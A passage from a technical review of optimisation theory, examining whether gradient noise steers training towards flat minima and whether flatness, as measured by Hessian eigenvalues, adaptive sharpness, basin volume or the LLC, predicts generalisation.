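$$\nabla L(\bar{w} + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar{w}) + xS\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S(\bar{w})$$

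The middle term changes sign with $x$, so it averages out over the swings. The last term doesn't, because $x^2$ is always positive, and gradient descent on that term reduces the sharpness. Wider swings reduce the sharpness faster, until it drops below $2/\eta$ and the swings shrink.

The model that multiplies its input by $ab$ shows this with no noise in its labels. As before, each step multiplies the imbalance $a^2 - b^2$ by $1 - \eta^2r^2$, where $r$ is the error in the output. Suppose training starts at $a = 2$ and $b = 0.51$, close to a perfect fit whose sharpness is 4.25. At a learning rate of 0.1, the error vanishes and the sharpness stays at about 4.2. At a learning rate of 0.5, the threshold is 4, so the error grows from 0.02 to about 0.2 before it vanishes. By then the sharpness has fallen to about 3.8. In real networks the sharpness usually ends closer to the threshold. Zhu, Wang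 and colleagues constructed a simple function that behaves this way and proved why in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022).

Cohen, Damian and colleagues used their explanation to derive a "central flow", an equation for the path of the weights with the swings averaged out. Its predictions closely matched the long-run loss curves of several kinds of network. They also found that RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, moves towards regions of lower curvature where it can take larger steps. Their derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training, but it shows where the SDE fails. When the batch is the whole training set, the SDE has no random term and reduces to gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Real training departs from that path once it reaches the edge of stability.

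Noise still matters. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that smaller batches also led SGD to regions of lower sharpness, though they could not predict the value. The stability condition above may explain why, since noise that grows with the distance from a minimum lowers the curvature at which training becomes unstable.

It is less clear whether a short fine-tuning run would reach the edge. In one of Cohen, Damian and colleagues' examples, a small vision transformer took about 2,900 steps to reach it, while Schreiber and Goldstein's training on insecure code lasted 43 updates. But a pretrained model might start much closer to the edge.

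### A penalty that comes from finite steps

Finite steps have a second effect, which appears even when training is stable. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that, on average over the order of the batches, a pass of SGD follows continuous gradient descent on a modified loss:

$$\tilde{L}(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}|g_k(w)|^2$$

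Here $g_k$ is the gradient on batch $k$ and $m$ is the number of batches in a pass. The added term is the gradient penalty that Geiping and colleagues used to help full-batch training match SGD.

The penalty arises because each step changes the gradient that the next batch will have. Take a pass with two batches, whose Hessians are $H_1$ and $H_2$. After a step on the first batch, the gradient on the second is about $g_2 - \eta H_2g_1$. Averaged over the two possible orders, the pass moves the weights by

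$$-\eta(g_1+g_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2(H_2g_1 + H_1g_2)$$

Continuous descent on the original loss for the same time would also include the products $H_1g_1$ and $H_2g_2$, which equal half the gradients of $|g_1|^2$ and $|g_2|^2$. Leaving them out therefore moves the weights towards places where the batch gradients are smaller.

Smith and colleagues then averaged over random ways of dividing the data into batches. For batches much smaller than the training set, the modified loss becomes

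$$L + \frac{\eta}{4}|G|^2 + \frac{\eta}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$$

The last term penalises disagreement between the gradients of individual examples, and the noise-to-step ratio $\eta/B$ sets its strength. Like the noise, the penalty vanishes at every perfect fit, so it doesn't favour one over another.

The theory assumes that the learning rate multiplied by the number of batches in a pass through the data is small, which Smith and colleagues call "an extreme approximation". It also fails at the edge of stability. On the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ with $\eta h = 0.1$, a gradient descent step multiplies the weight by 0.9, and the modified loss predicts 0.9003. With $\eta h = 2.2$, the step multiplies the weight by −1.2, but the modified loss predicts 0.01.

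Nevertheless, the penalty explained a good deal in experiments. Smith and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate of $2^{-9}$ and added the penalty explicitly to the loss. This raised test accuracy, and the best penalty strength was $2^{-6}$. Without the explicit penalty, the best learning rate was also $2^{-6}$, as expected if high learning rates help through the implicit penalty.

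They then tried to separate the effect of finite steps from that of temperature, which they defined as $\eta/B$. In n-step SGD, training takes $n$ steps of length $\eta/n$ on the same batch before moving to the next. For small learning rates, these steps have almost the same effect as one step of length $\eta$, so the temperature is unchanged, but the penalty is $n$ times weaker. With the best learning rate for each method, a residual network reached 93.5% accuracy with ordinary SGD but only 88.8% with 16 steps per batch, even though the latter made 16 times as many updates. Ordinary SGD also did better when the number of updates was equal. Temperature alone therefore doesn't determine accuracy.

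Li, Malladi and Arora's finding that shortening the steps made little difference is compatible with this result if SGD's advantage comes mainly from avoiding places where the examples' gradients disagree, an effect that the SDE produces through its noise instead of a penalty. Their SVAG method divides the step length by $l$ and multiplies the variance by $l$, so it should leave the penalty on $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ roughly as strong as before, while n-step SGD divides that penalty by $n$.

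The two teams disagree about how the order of examples matters. Smith and colleagues' derivation relies on each example appearing once per pass, but Li, Malladi and Arora found similar accuracy whether they drew examples with or without replacement. Li and colleagues suggest that Smith and colleagues' theory may not apply at the higher learning rates they used, or that an effect derived for one pass may not persist over hundreds.

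### The dispute over heavy-tailed noise

The SDE's other assumption, that the noise is Gaussian, matters most for escape from sharp minima. An average of many independent quantities tends towards a Gaussian distribution only if their variance is finite. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that gradient noise breaks this condition because very large errors are too common. They modelled the noise with an $\alpha$-stable distribution, which is Gaussian when the tail index $\alpha$ is 2. When $\alpha$ is below 2, the variance is infinite and the probability density of a large error $x$ falls as $1/|x|^{\alpha+1}$, so a lower $\alpha$ means heavier tails.

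Heavy-tailed noise would change how training leaves a valley. With Gaussian noise, the escape time depends mainly on the height of the barrier. Heavy-tailed noise occasionally produces a single jump long enough to leave the valley, so the escape time depends on the valley's width and hardly at all on the barrier's height. Training would therefore leave narrow valleys quickly, even deep ones. This would support premise 2 without the extremely long training times that the Gaussian theory often implies.

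But it would weaken premise 1. The typical size of an average of $B$ such errors is proportional to $B^{1/\alpha - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, increasing the batch from 4 to 128 would reduce the noise by a factor of only 3.2, compared with 5.7 for Gaussian noise.

Şimşekli and colleagues estimated the tail index for fully connected and convolutional image classifiers and found heavy tails in every case. Larger batches hardly changed the index. A longer version, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), added a theorem linking the tail index to how fast SGD converges.

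The main reply is that correlated noise can look heavy-tailed in their test. The test adds up blocks of noise values and measures how fast the sums grow with block size. Sums of independent Gaussian values grow like the square root of their number, while sums of heavy-tailed values grow faster. But sums of Gaussian values also grow faster when the values tend to share the same sign. Xie and colleagues objected that the test assumes identically distributed noise in every weight, and Li, Malladi and Arora proved that it can give any tail index from 1 to 2 for Gaussian noise. By their formula, if the noise in 1,000 weights is Gaussian and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the test gives a tail index of 1.2.

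Other evidence suggests that gradient noise in image classifiers is Gaussian. Li, Malladi and Arora found that the measured variance did not keep growing as they sampled more batches, which it would have done if the true variance were infinite. They also found that replacing the real noise with Gaussian noise barely changed accuracy. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* likewise found finite variance and evidence for a Gaussian shape. Language models may be different. Li, Malladi and Arora cite a study of BERT in which the measured variance had not settled after 10 million samples.

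### When noise leads to sharper minima

If SGD favours places where the examples' gradients agree, it will reach flat minima only where agreement and flatness coincide. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) solved a model in which they don't always coincide. The model is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. The training labels are a linear function of the input plus noise, whose strength may differ from one output to another. Many combinations of matrices fit the data equally well, and some are arbitrarily sharp.

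Xu and colleagues start from Smith and colleagues' modified loss and let the learning rate approach zero. The solution is then the best fit with the smallest gradient fluctuations (the average squared length of the gradients). They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. With a squared-error loss, both quantities are sums of how strongly each output responds to the weights, but the fluctuations weight each output in proportion to its label noise, while the trace weights all outputs equally.

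A small case shows the difference. Suppose two layers have to copy two independent inputs, each of variance 1, to two outputs. Let the first layer multiply input $i$ by $b_i$ and the second by $a_i$, so that a good fit needs $a_ib_i = 1$. If the label noise has variance 1 on the first output and $\sigma^2$ on the second, the trace $T$ and the fluctuations $F$ are

$$T = 2(a_1^2 + a_2^2) + 2(b_1^2 + b_2^2)$$

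$$F = 2(a_1^2 + \sigma^2a_2^2) + (1+\sigma^2)(b_1^2 + b_2^2)$$

With equal noise, $\sigma = 1$ and $F$ equals $T$, so the solution with the smallest fluctuations is also the flattest, with every weight equal to 1. With unequal noise, the smallest $F$ occurs at $a_1^2 = \sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)/2}$ and $a_2^2 = a_1^2/\sigma$. This gives:

| $\sigma$ | Trace at the solution SGD selects | Trace at the flattest solution |
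|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 8 |
| 100 | 145.7 | 8 |

When $\sigma$ is large, the second layer's gradients contain the second output's noise in proportion to $b_1$ and $b_2$. Making $b_1$ small reduces these fluctuations, but then $a_1$ has to be large, which makes the minimum sharp. For very deep networks with very uneven noise, the selected solution is sharper than the flattest one by a factor of about $\sigma$ or $1/\sigma$, whichever is larger.

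In this model, SGD selects the flattest solution only if the noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across the outputs. This is consistent with the earlier proofs that label noise leads to flat minima because, as Xu and colleagues point out, those proofs dealt with a single output, where the noise can't be uneven.

The final sharpness doesn't depend on the starting weights, so training sharpens a run that starts flatter than the selected solution and flattens one that starts sharper. This sharpening needs gradient noise, unlike the kind Cohen and colleagues observed. It stopped when Xu and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch training partway through a run. They also found that more uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including recurrent networks and transformers, with both squared-error and cross-entropy losses.

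The exact result requires a linear network, a squared-error loss, label noise that is independent of the input and a learning rate close to zero. It describes where training ends up but not how long it takes to get there. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, very uneven noise made convergence so slow that the sharpness levelled off below its predicted value. They say that the result doesn't explain the edge of stability, and they leave open whether a high learning rate would suppress the sharpening.

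Xu and colleagues suggest that language data have very uneven noise, because words like "the" are often easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not. If they are right, small batches could lead a language model to a sharper solution than full-batch training would, which is the opposite of premise 2.

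## Flatness: how it is measured and whether it predicts generalisation

According to premise 3, flat minima generalise better. Testing this requires a measure of flatness, but the common measures can rank the same two minima differently. Some give different values for two networks that compute the same function. The evidence also depends on whether the flatter minimum came from a smaller batch, a different optimiser or less training data.

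### Curvature and the rise in loss

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, $\lambda_{\max}$, measures only the curvature along the sharpest direction. The trace is the sum of the curvatures, so one very sharp direction can give the same trace as many mildly sharp ones. For example, curvatures of 100 and 0 give the same trace as 50 and 50.

Two other measures use the loss itself. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights, and average-case sharpness is the mean rise when every weight receives random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\rho$. At a minimum, when $\rho$ is small,

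$$\max_{|\delta|\le\rho} L(w+\delta) - L(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\lambda_{\max}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,L(w+\delta) - L(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

With a small radius, these measures therefore give the same information as the eigenvalue and the trace. A larger radius also reflects the shape of the loss further out. Away from a minimum, the worst-case rise mostly measures the slope. The average-case rise can miss a steep direction, because in a network with a million weights a random change has only about a thousandth of its length along any one direction.

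### The rescaling objection

In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out a problem with all four measures. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's outputs the same. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) recount how Dinh and colleagues used this kind of rescaling to make any such network sharper without changing its loss on training data or new data.

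The model that multiplies its input by $ab$ has the same symmetry. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, the Hessian at a perfect fit is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues are $a^2+b^2$ and 0. The largest eigenvalue is 2 at $a = b = 1$ and about 100 at $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$. Both settings multiply the input by $ab = 1$, so they generalise equally well, but the second is about fifty times sharper.

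This shows that a sharp minimum can generalise, but not that a flat one can fail, because rescaling can increase sharpness without limit but can only reduce it so far. On the curve $ab = 1$, for example, the largest eigenvalue can't fall below 2. Vardhan and colleagues similarly argue that in larger networks, rescaling can make every good fit sharp but can't make every bad fit as flat as the flattest fit. Ordinary training might also never produce such lopsided weights, in which case the plain measures could still rank the networks that developers train.

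### Measures that allow for scale

Adaptive sharpness deals with rescaling by limiting each weight's change in proportion to its size. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, define the worst-case version as

$$\max_{|\delta/w|\le\rho} L(w+\delta) - L(w)$$

where $\delta/w$ divides each change by the weight it applies to. (They average this over small sets of training examples.) For small $\rho$, this amounts to multiplying each entry $H_{ij}$ of the Hessian by $|w_iw_j|$. In the $ab$ model, every entry of the adjusted Hessian is then 1 at every perfect fit, so its largest eigenvalue is always 2.

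Adaptive sharpness still depends on the size of a classifier's outputs. If a network already classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its last layer by a number above 1 makes it more confident without changing any answer. As this number grows, the cross-entropy loss and the adaptive sharpness both eventually fall towards zero. One remedy is to rescale the outputs to a fixed spread before computing the loss.

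Basin volume is the size of the region around a minimum where the loss stays below a threshold. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) estimates it by moving away from the minimum in random directions and recording the distance $r$ at which the loss crosses the threshold. For $n$ weights, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$. With a million weights, a distance 1% longer than another adds about $10^{4321}$ times as much to the average, so the longest distance in the sample determines the estimate.

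The method also leaves out any part of the region that a straight line from the minimum can't reach without leaving the region. In the $ab$ model, the settings with a loss below 0.005 form an infinitely long strip along the curve, with infinite area. The part that straight lines from $(1, 1)$ can reach has a finite area. The part reachable from $(10, 0.1)$ has the same area, because multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 preserves areas. In a larger network, rescaling changes the volume if the two layers have different numbers of weights.

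The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how quickly that volume shrinks as the threshold approaches the minimum loss. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give the volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, for small $\varepsilon$, as roughly

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

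where $\lambda$ is the LLC, and $c$ and $m$ are constants. For one weight with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, the width of the region is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/h}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$ whatever the curvature $h$. For a loss of $w^4$, which is more level at the bottom, $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{4}$. With $n$ weights and positive curvature in every direction, $\lambda = n/2$, and level directions lower it.

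The LLC is the most robust of these measures because no smooth, reversible change of coordinates alters it. But it counts only how many directions affect the loss. It leaves out the constant $c$, which depends on how strongly they affect it, and so doesn't distinguish a minimum of curvature 100 from one of curvature 1.

| Measure | At $a=b=1$ | At $a=10$, $b=0.1$ | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
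| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100 | All directions but the sharpest |
| Trace | 2 | 100 | How directions share the curvature |
| Worst-case rise, $\rho = 0.01$ | 0.0001 | 0.005 | How many directions are steep |
| Average-case rise, $\rho = 0.01$ | 0.0001 | 0.005 | Which directions are steep |
| Adaptive worst-case rise, $\rho = 0.01$ | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | The absolute size of the weights |
| Basin volume | Same at both | Same at both | Regions out of straight-line reach |
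| LLC | ½ | ½ | How steep the curved directions are |

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. With $n$ training examples, the negative logarithm of the posterior mass around a minimum is about $nL + \lambda\log n$, where $L$ is the average loss and $\lambda$ is the LLC. If two solutions fit 6,000 examples equally well but one has an LLC lower by 10, that solution has about $6{,}000^{10}$, or $10^{38}$, times the posterior mass of the other. An average loss just 0.0145 higher would cancel this advantage.

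Measures that ignore rescaling are a problem for the argument from noise, because noise can lower the trace without changing the function, as label noise does in the $ab$ model. Premises 2 and 3 support each other only if the noise lowers the same measure that predicts generalisation.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Flatness has a theoretical link to generalisation through PAC-Bayes theorems, which bound the loss of a randomly perturbed network on new data. Let $P$ be a probability distribution over the weights, chosen before seeing the data, and let $Q$ be any other distribution, which may depend on the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, a standard version states that, with probability at least $1-p$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

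$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\,L_{\text{new}}(w) \le \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\,L_{\text{train}}(w) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/p)}{2n}}$$

In words, the average loss on new data exceeds the average training loss by at most an amount that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $Q$ and $P$ and shrinks with more training data. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

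Let $Q$ add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to each trained weight, and let $P$ add the same noise to the starting weights. If training moved the weights a distance $D$, the KL divergence is $D^2/(2s^2)$. At a flat minimum, $s$ can be larger before the training loss rises, which makes the KL divergence smaller.

Suppose $D = 10$, $n = 50{,}000$ and $p = 0.05$. If a flat minimum tolerates noise of 0.1 per weight, the last term is 0.22, so the bound guarantees something. If a sharp minimum tolerates only 0.01, the term is 2.2, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. (Choosing $s$ after training adds a little to the bound.)

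The PAC-Bayes bound depends on how far the weights moved as well as on flatness, so flatness alone does not guarantee good generalisation. According to *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026), the PAC-Bayes bounds behind a well-known method for finding flat minima also depend on the number of weights, and in many cases may be too loose to guarantee anything.

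Even a correct bound may rank networks wrongly. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of the VC dimension, a classical measure of how many different labellings a class of models can fit. Bounds based on it favour low values, but in practice model classes with higher values typically generalise better.

### Correlation studies

Researchers have therefore trained many networks and checked whether the flatter ones do better on new data. In 2020 Yiding Jiang and colleagues published a large study of image classifiers trained with many different settings on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, the study found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation, though not for the standard definitions of sharpness. Worst-case measures have mostly predicted generalisation better than average-case ones.

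Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues criticised Jiang and colleagues' method the same year, because a measure can do well on average over many settings and still fail badly in some of them. They proposed judging a measure by how well it holds up across all the settings.

Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the tests to larger and more modern networks, mostly transformers, the architecture behind language models. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training examples, because changing either changes the loss surface. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, which is the share of network pairs in which the sharper network has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower. $\tau$ ranges from −1 to 1, and if premise 3 is right, it should be clearly positive.

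Across 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, worst-case adaptive sharpness had a correlation with test error that was close to zero or negative. The networks differed in weight decay, image alterations and two methods that randomly switch off parts of the network during training. Scaling the outputs to a fixed spread did not produce a clear positive correlation.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to classify ImageNet images, and BERT, an earlier language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Across their experiments, sharpness tended to vary with training settings such as the learning rate. A higher learning rate improved generalisation on some tasks and worsened it on others, so flatness also appeared to help on some and hurt on others. Earlier studies may have found flatness helpful because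 the settings that made their networks flatter also improved accuracy for another reason.

In several cases, sharper networks did better on shifted data, such as altered versions of the ImageNet test set. Accuracy on shifted data comes closer to measuring breadth than ordinary test accuracy does, although recognising an altered photograph is still the task the network trained on.

These results count against the strong hypothesis that sharpness and generalisation are correlated. Andriushchenko and colleagues also state a weaker hypothesis, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. This would be enough for premise 3 if gradient noise took training all the way to the flattest minima.

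### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Correlations can't separate the effect of flatness from that of the settings that produced it, so a more direct test is to train for flatness. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues proposed in 2021, replaces the loss at the current weights with the highest loss nearby:

$$\min_w\;\max_{|v|\le r} L(w+v)$$

If the earlier minimum with a curvature of 100 has a loss of 0 and the one with a curvature of 1 has a loss of 0.1, the sharp minimum is better under the ordinary training objective. With a radius $r$ of 0.1, the worst nearby loss is 0.5 at the sharp minimum and 0.105 at the flat one, so the flat one is better under SAM's objective.

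Finding the worst nearby point exactly would be expensive. SAM instead takes a step of length $r$ straight uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(w_k + r\,\frac{\nabla L(w_k)}{|\nabla L(w_k)|}\right)$$

SAM often improves accuracy, but flatness may not be the reason. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained image classifiers with and without SAM, from the same ten sets of starting weights and with the same order of examples. They used two measures that allow for rescaling. The Fisher–Rao norm combines each weight with its gradient, while relative flatness combines the last layer's curvatures with the size of its weights. Despite the name, a higher relative flatness means a sharper minimum. For the network ResNet-18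 on CIFAR-10, the averages were:

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.07 | 60 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 0.13 | 89 |
| Altered images | 99% | 88.6% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Altered images and SAM | 98% | 90.8% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

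The baseline was the flattest network by both measures and had the lowest test accuracy. Adding SAM raised both the accuracy and the measured sharpness in every case. On TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43, so SAM doesn't always increase sharpness.

Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharper minima can reflect a more complex function, which some tasks need. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points and then moved the rings closer together. Every network classified new points perfectly, but both sharpness measures rose as the gap narrowed.

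The measures ranked the baseline, the worst network, as the flattest, and its confidence might explain part of this result. Once a network fits its training pictures perfectly, as the baseline had, further training with a cross-entropy loss makes it more confident, which shrinks its gradients and curvatures. Training on altered images keeps the loss higher. The baseline's low sharpness may therefore reflect how completely it memorised the pictures rather than a broad region of good solutions.

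Fan and colleagues measured flatness by basin volume and found the opposite effect. In their experiments, SAM reached larger basins than a version of Adam did and modestly improved test accuracy. Whether SAM reaches flatter minima thus depends on the measure, though it improved accuracy in both studies.

### When the flattest fits generalise

The weaker hypothesis, that the very flattest minima generalise, is precise enough to prove or disprove in simple models. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied a task in which each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The other numbers are irrelevant. They used ReLU networks with two layers and measured sharpness by the trace. With a squared-error loss and $n$ training examples, the trace at a perfect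 fit is

$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\nabla f(x_i)|^2$$

where $\nabla f(x_i)$ is the gradient of the network's output on example $i$. The flattest fits are therefore those whose outputs on the training examples respond least to changes in the weights.

If the units have no biases (constants added to their inputs), every flattest fit generalises, given somewhat more than $d$ examples. This no longer holds when the first layer has biases. A bias can make a unit respond to one training example and no other input, so a network with one such unit per example fits all the labels and outputs zero on every other input. With $d = 30$ and 100 training examples, this network fails on all of the roughly one billion inputs outside the training set.

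This memorising network is nevertheless as flat as possible. Each example adds at least $2\sqrt{d+1}$ to the sum above, so the lowest possible trace is about 22.3 when $d = 30$. Both the memorising network and a network with four active units that computes the product correctly for every input reach that value, so the trace cannot be used to choose between them.

Wen and colleagues then trained four kinds of network with SAM at a batch size of one:

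| Network | Do all the flattest fits generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Biases and simplified batch normalisation | Yes, under an extra condition on the data | Yes |
| Biases and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the network with biases, SAM reached a much flatter minimum than full-batch training with weight decay did, but generalised much worse. With layer normalisation, which rescales the signals separately for each example, SAM generalised almost perfectly, even though equally flat memorising solutions exist. Something other than flatness must have led SAM to the solution that generalises, and Wen and colleagues do not know what it was.

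Schliserman and colleagues found similar failures in convex problems, which have a single bowl-shaped valley and are usually the easiest to analyse. They defined flatness very strictly, requiring the training loss to be exactly zero everywhere within some distance of the minimum. They then built a problem where a flat minimum does badly on new data while a sharp one does as well as possible.

For example, suppose each training example tests a random half of 10,000 weights and penalises any tested weight outside the range from −1 to 1. With ten examples, about ten weights go untested. Setting one of these to 5 and all the others to 0 gives zero training loss, and so does any nearby setting. But half of all new examples will test that weight and penalise it. The minimum is flat because the training data never tested the weight, so its flatness doesn't indicate how the model will do on data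 that does. Similarly, training only on code doesn't test anything that affects only the model's answers on other subjects.

Schliserman and colleagues also proved that algorithms designed to find flat minima can generalise badly in convex problems. Gradient descent on SAM's exact objective can reach a flat minimum that generalises badly, and SAM itself can reach a sharp one that does too. Plain gradient descent and SGD are known to generalise well under the same conditions.

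Vardhan and colleagues report positive results for multi-index models, in which the inputs are Gaussian and the labels depend on only a few directions of the input. They object that the earlier counterexamples rely on special inputs made of 0s, 1s and −1s. They report that when two-layer ReLU networks are fitted to about as many examples as there are input dimensions, fits whose first layer points away from the relevant directions have a trace at least about $\sqrt{n}$ times the minimum, even after the most favourable rescaling. They conclude that all the flattest fits generalise when the labels are sums of functions of single directions, provided that the labels contain very little noise.

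The second conclusion seems too broad for ReLU networks. If there are no more examples than input dimensions, a unit can respond to only one training example, even without a bias. A network made of such units memorises the labels and, by Wen and colleagues' calculation, has the lowest possible trace. Vardhan and colleagues calculate a much higher trace for this network because their formula is based on each unit responding to a typical share of the inputs. They chose the first-layer weights at random in their experiments, so they did not test such networks. The flattest fit generalised in every case they tested except a ReLU network whose labels depended on one direction.

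The type of loss matters as well. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, compared squared error with logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy. Earlier work had proved that, for networks with one input and a squared-error loss, flat solutions can't overfit noisy data. Under logistic loss they can. Qiao and Wang constructed a network that outputs $+\gamma$ or $-\gamma$ on each training point, to match its label, and proved that the largest eigenvalue is at most of order

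$$(n^2\gamma + 1)\,e^{-\gamma}$$

As $\gamma$ grows, this approaches zero, whatever the labels are. A network that memorises random labels with enough confidence can therefore be arbitrarily flat. Flat solutions do generalise where the network remains uncertain, under some further conditions. Language models are trained with cross-entropy, so the result for confident networks is a reason not to treat low curvature in a fine-tuned model as evidence of a simple solution.

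### More data, smaller basins

Fan and colleagues tested premise 3 by varying the amount of training data. They trained small networks on between 60 and 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, then measured each network's basin using only the loss on the smallest set of 60 pictures. Every network fitted those 60 pictures, so each was a minimum of the same loss.

The network trained on 60 pictures had the largest basin but reached 67.5% accuracy on new digits, while the network trained on all 60,000 had a far smaller basin and reached 97.7%. On this loss surface, the sharper solution generalised better, and training on 60 pictures did not reach it.

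Each network's basin also tended to shrink as its training set grew. For these digit classifiers, the longest distance to the edge of the basin was proportional to the number of examples raised to the power −0.18, so a thousand times as much data cut that distance to about 29% of its original value. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the power was −0.23.

Most networks with small basins still generalise poorly. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled pictures to the training set, the resulting networks had much smaller basins and did poorly on new pictures. Wrong labels equal to about 3% of the original data were enough to make a noticeable difference. Training with smaller batches led to larger basins and better accuracy, much as Keskar and colleagues had found with a different measure.

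Flatness therefore predicts generalisation best when the training data stay the same and only the optimiser or batch size changes. This comparison also matters most for the argument from noise. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments with transformers show that flatness isn't a reliable predictor even then.

### The volume hypothesis

Large basins might be easy to find simply because they take up more of the weight space. According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise because simple functions occupy far more of that space than complicated ones, and the probability that training reaches a given low-loss solution is roughly proportional to its volume.

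Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish several versions of the idea that training resembles Bayesian sampling. The strongest is that training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior. They think this is probably false, partly because gradient noise is stronger in sharp directions and so distorts the distribution within a basin. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending in a basin is proportional to that basin's share of the distribution of starting weights.

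Under this hypothesis, any method that samples low-loss solutions without bias would favour flat minima, with or without gradient noise. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues had earlier found that drawing weights at random until a network fit the data gave similar generalisation to gradient descent, though only on very simple tasks. The success of full-batch training also fits this hypothesis.

Scherlis and Belrose estimated a network's "local volume", the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would land in a region around the network's own weights where its behaviour stays almost identical. They set the edge of the region where the KL divergence from the original network's predictions reaches 0.01. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the probability was about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

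The negative logarithm of this probability is the number of bits needed to describe the network, if the distribution of starting weights serves as the code. For Pythia 31M it is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 commonly used to store one. The estimate may therefore be too high, or the code may be a poor one. Scherlis and Belrose found that simple random sampling vastly underestimates the volume. They improved the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close it is to the true value.

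They then trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one by rewarding it for poor performance on a separate set of pictures while also training it to fit the normal data. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, as the hypothesis predicts. This was true even when they measured volume using only clean training pictures, on which both networks behaved alike.

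For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, around the time the losses on ordinary new pictures and on the poison pictures diverged sharply. Local volume generally shrinks as a network learns more, so a large volume can mean either that a network has found a simple solution or that it hasn't learned much yet.

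The choice of measure matters a lot in grokking, where a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to generalise. Fan and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers modulo 97 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97). The basin volume shrank steadily throughout training, including while test accuracy rose, so by this measure the general solution was sharper than the memorised one.

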